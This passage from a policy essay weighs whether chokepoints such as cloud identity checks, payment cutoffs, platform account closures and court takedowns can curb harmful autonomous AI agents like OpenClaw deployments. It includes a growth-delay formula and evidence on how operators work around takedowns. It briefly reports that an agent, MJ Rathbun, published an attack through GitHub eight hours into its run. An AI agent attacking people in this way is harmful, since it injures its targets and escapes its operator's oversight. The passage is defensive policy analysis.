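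In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A company could have avoided some of these duties by running an approved anti-abuse programme. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule by early December 2026. A cloud company would have to ask every customer some questions to find out which ones are foreign, and false documents would be as much of a problem as they are for telephone companies.

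Cloud companies in mainland China already have to check customers' real names, so they probably know the identities of many of the OpenClaw operators they host. This may not help a victim in another country, who would need a Chinese company or court to hand over the records.

Payment was a good chokepoint for spam because the spammers were selling something to the public. An agent that commits fraud also has to collect money, though it may be able to use cryptocurrency. MJ Rathbun sold nothing, so it had no income to cut off. Its operator only had to pay for whatever models and computing the agent used.

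MJ Rathbun did not need its own domain name either, because it could publish through GitHub, but it needed an account that other programmers could see. If an agent's purpose is to reach people, the platform those people use may be harder to replace than the model or the server.

### Are chokepoints worth using?

One argument against takedowns is that operators can recover from them or work around them. IPIDEA was larger five months after its takedown than before it, NetNut's customers could find most of its addresses elsewhere, and G3Proxy's operators moved their servers to China. A determined operator needs only one willing supplier. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on civil takedowns, also told Uren that criminals "move in seconds" while the legal process can take months. That would be too slow to stop an agent like MJ Rathbun, which published its attack eight hours into its run.

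But a temporary measure can still be useful. IPIDEA had about a quarter fewer devices for months, which probably made some crimes harder or more expensive. The booters that came back lost most of their visitors, which suggests that customers are easier to discourage than sellers. Many people who run OpenClaw are probably more like those customers, because they have no criminal business to protect. Some would give up if a cloud company closed their account.

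A temporary reduction is worth less when the problem is growing fast. If an action removes a share *c* of the harmful agents, and the rest keep growing at the old rate, then

time gained = doubling time × log₂[1 ÷ (1 − *c*)].

Removing a quarter of the agents sets their growth back by about five months if their number doubles every year, but by less than two weeks if it doubles every month. The number of visible copies of OpenClaw grew more than 20-fold in under a week in January 2026. At that pace, which never lasts long, removing even 90% of them would have set growth back by only about five days.

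The formula also assumes that the remaining operators do not change their behaviour. The delay will be longer if the action frightens off newcomers, but could be shorter if the action attracts publicity or operators learn from it to spread their servers across several countries.

Such effects are easy to misread, as the fall in visible OpenClaw copies shows. CyberDesserts compares the 135,000 copies SecurityScorecard counted in February with the 63,070 counted in March, and credits public warnings for much of the fall. Different organisations produced the two counts, so some of the fall may come from their methods. An owner who heeds the warnings may also only hide the control page from the internet, which protects the owner from hackers but still lets the agent send messages and visit websites.

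The evidence supports using chokepoints where a few companies supply something that is hard for operators to replace and can refuse one customer without hurting many others. Closing a harmful agent's account on a major platform usually meets both conditions. Blocking every home IP address that has carried proxy traffic meets neither, because the operator can switch to another household's connection in seconds while the first household may stay blocked.

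Someone also has to keep repeating the refusals, since most of the measured effects faded within months. This is difficult for takedowns that need a court order. Uren notes that even Google has carried out only a handful of them in its history. Seymour wants Congress to create a specialised court to speed them up. That court would also need a quick way to hear from lawful customers, who could lose their websites if it disconnected a whole hosting company like McColo.
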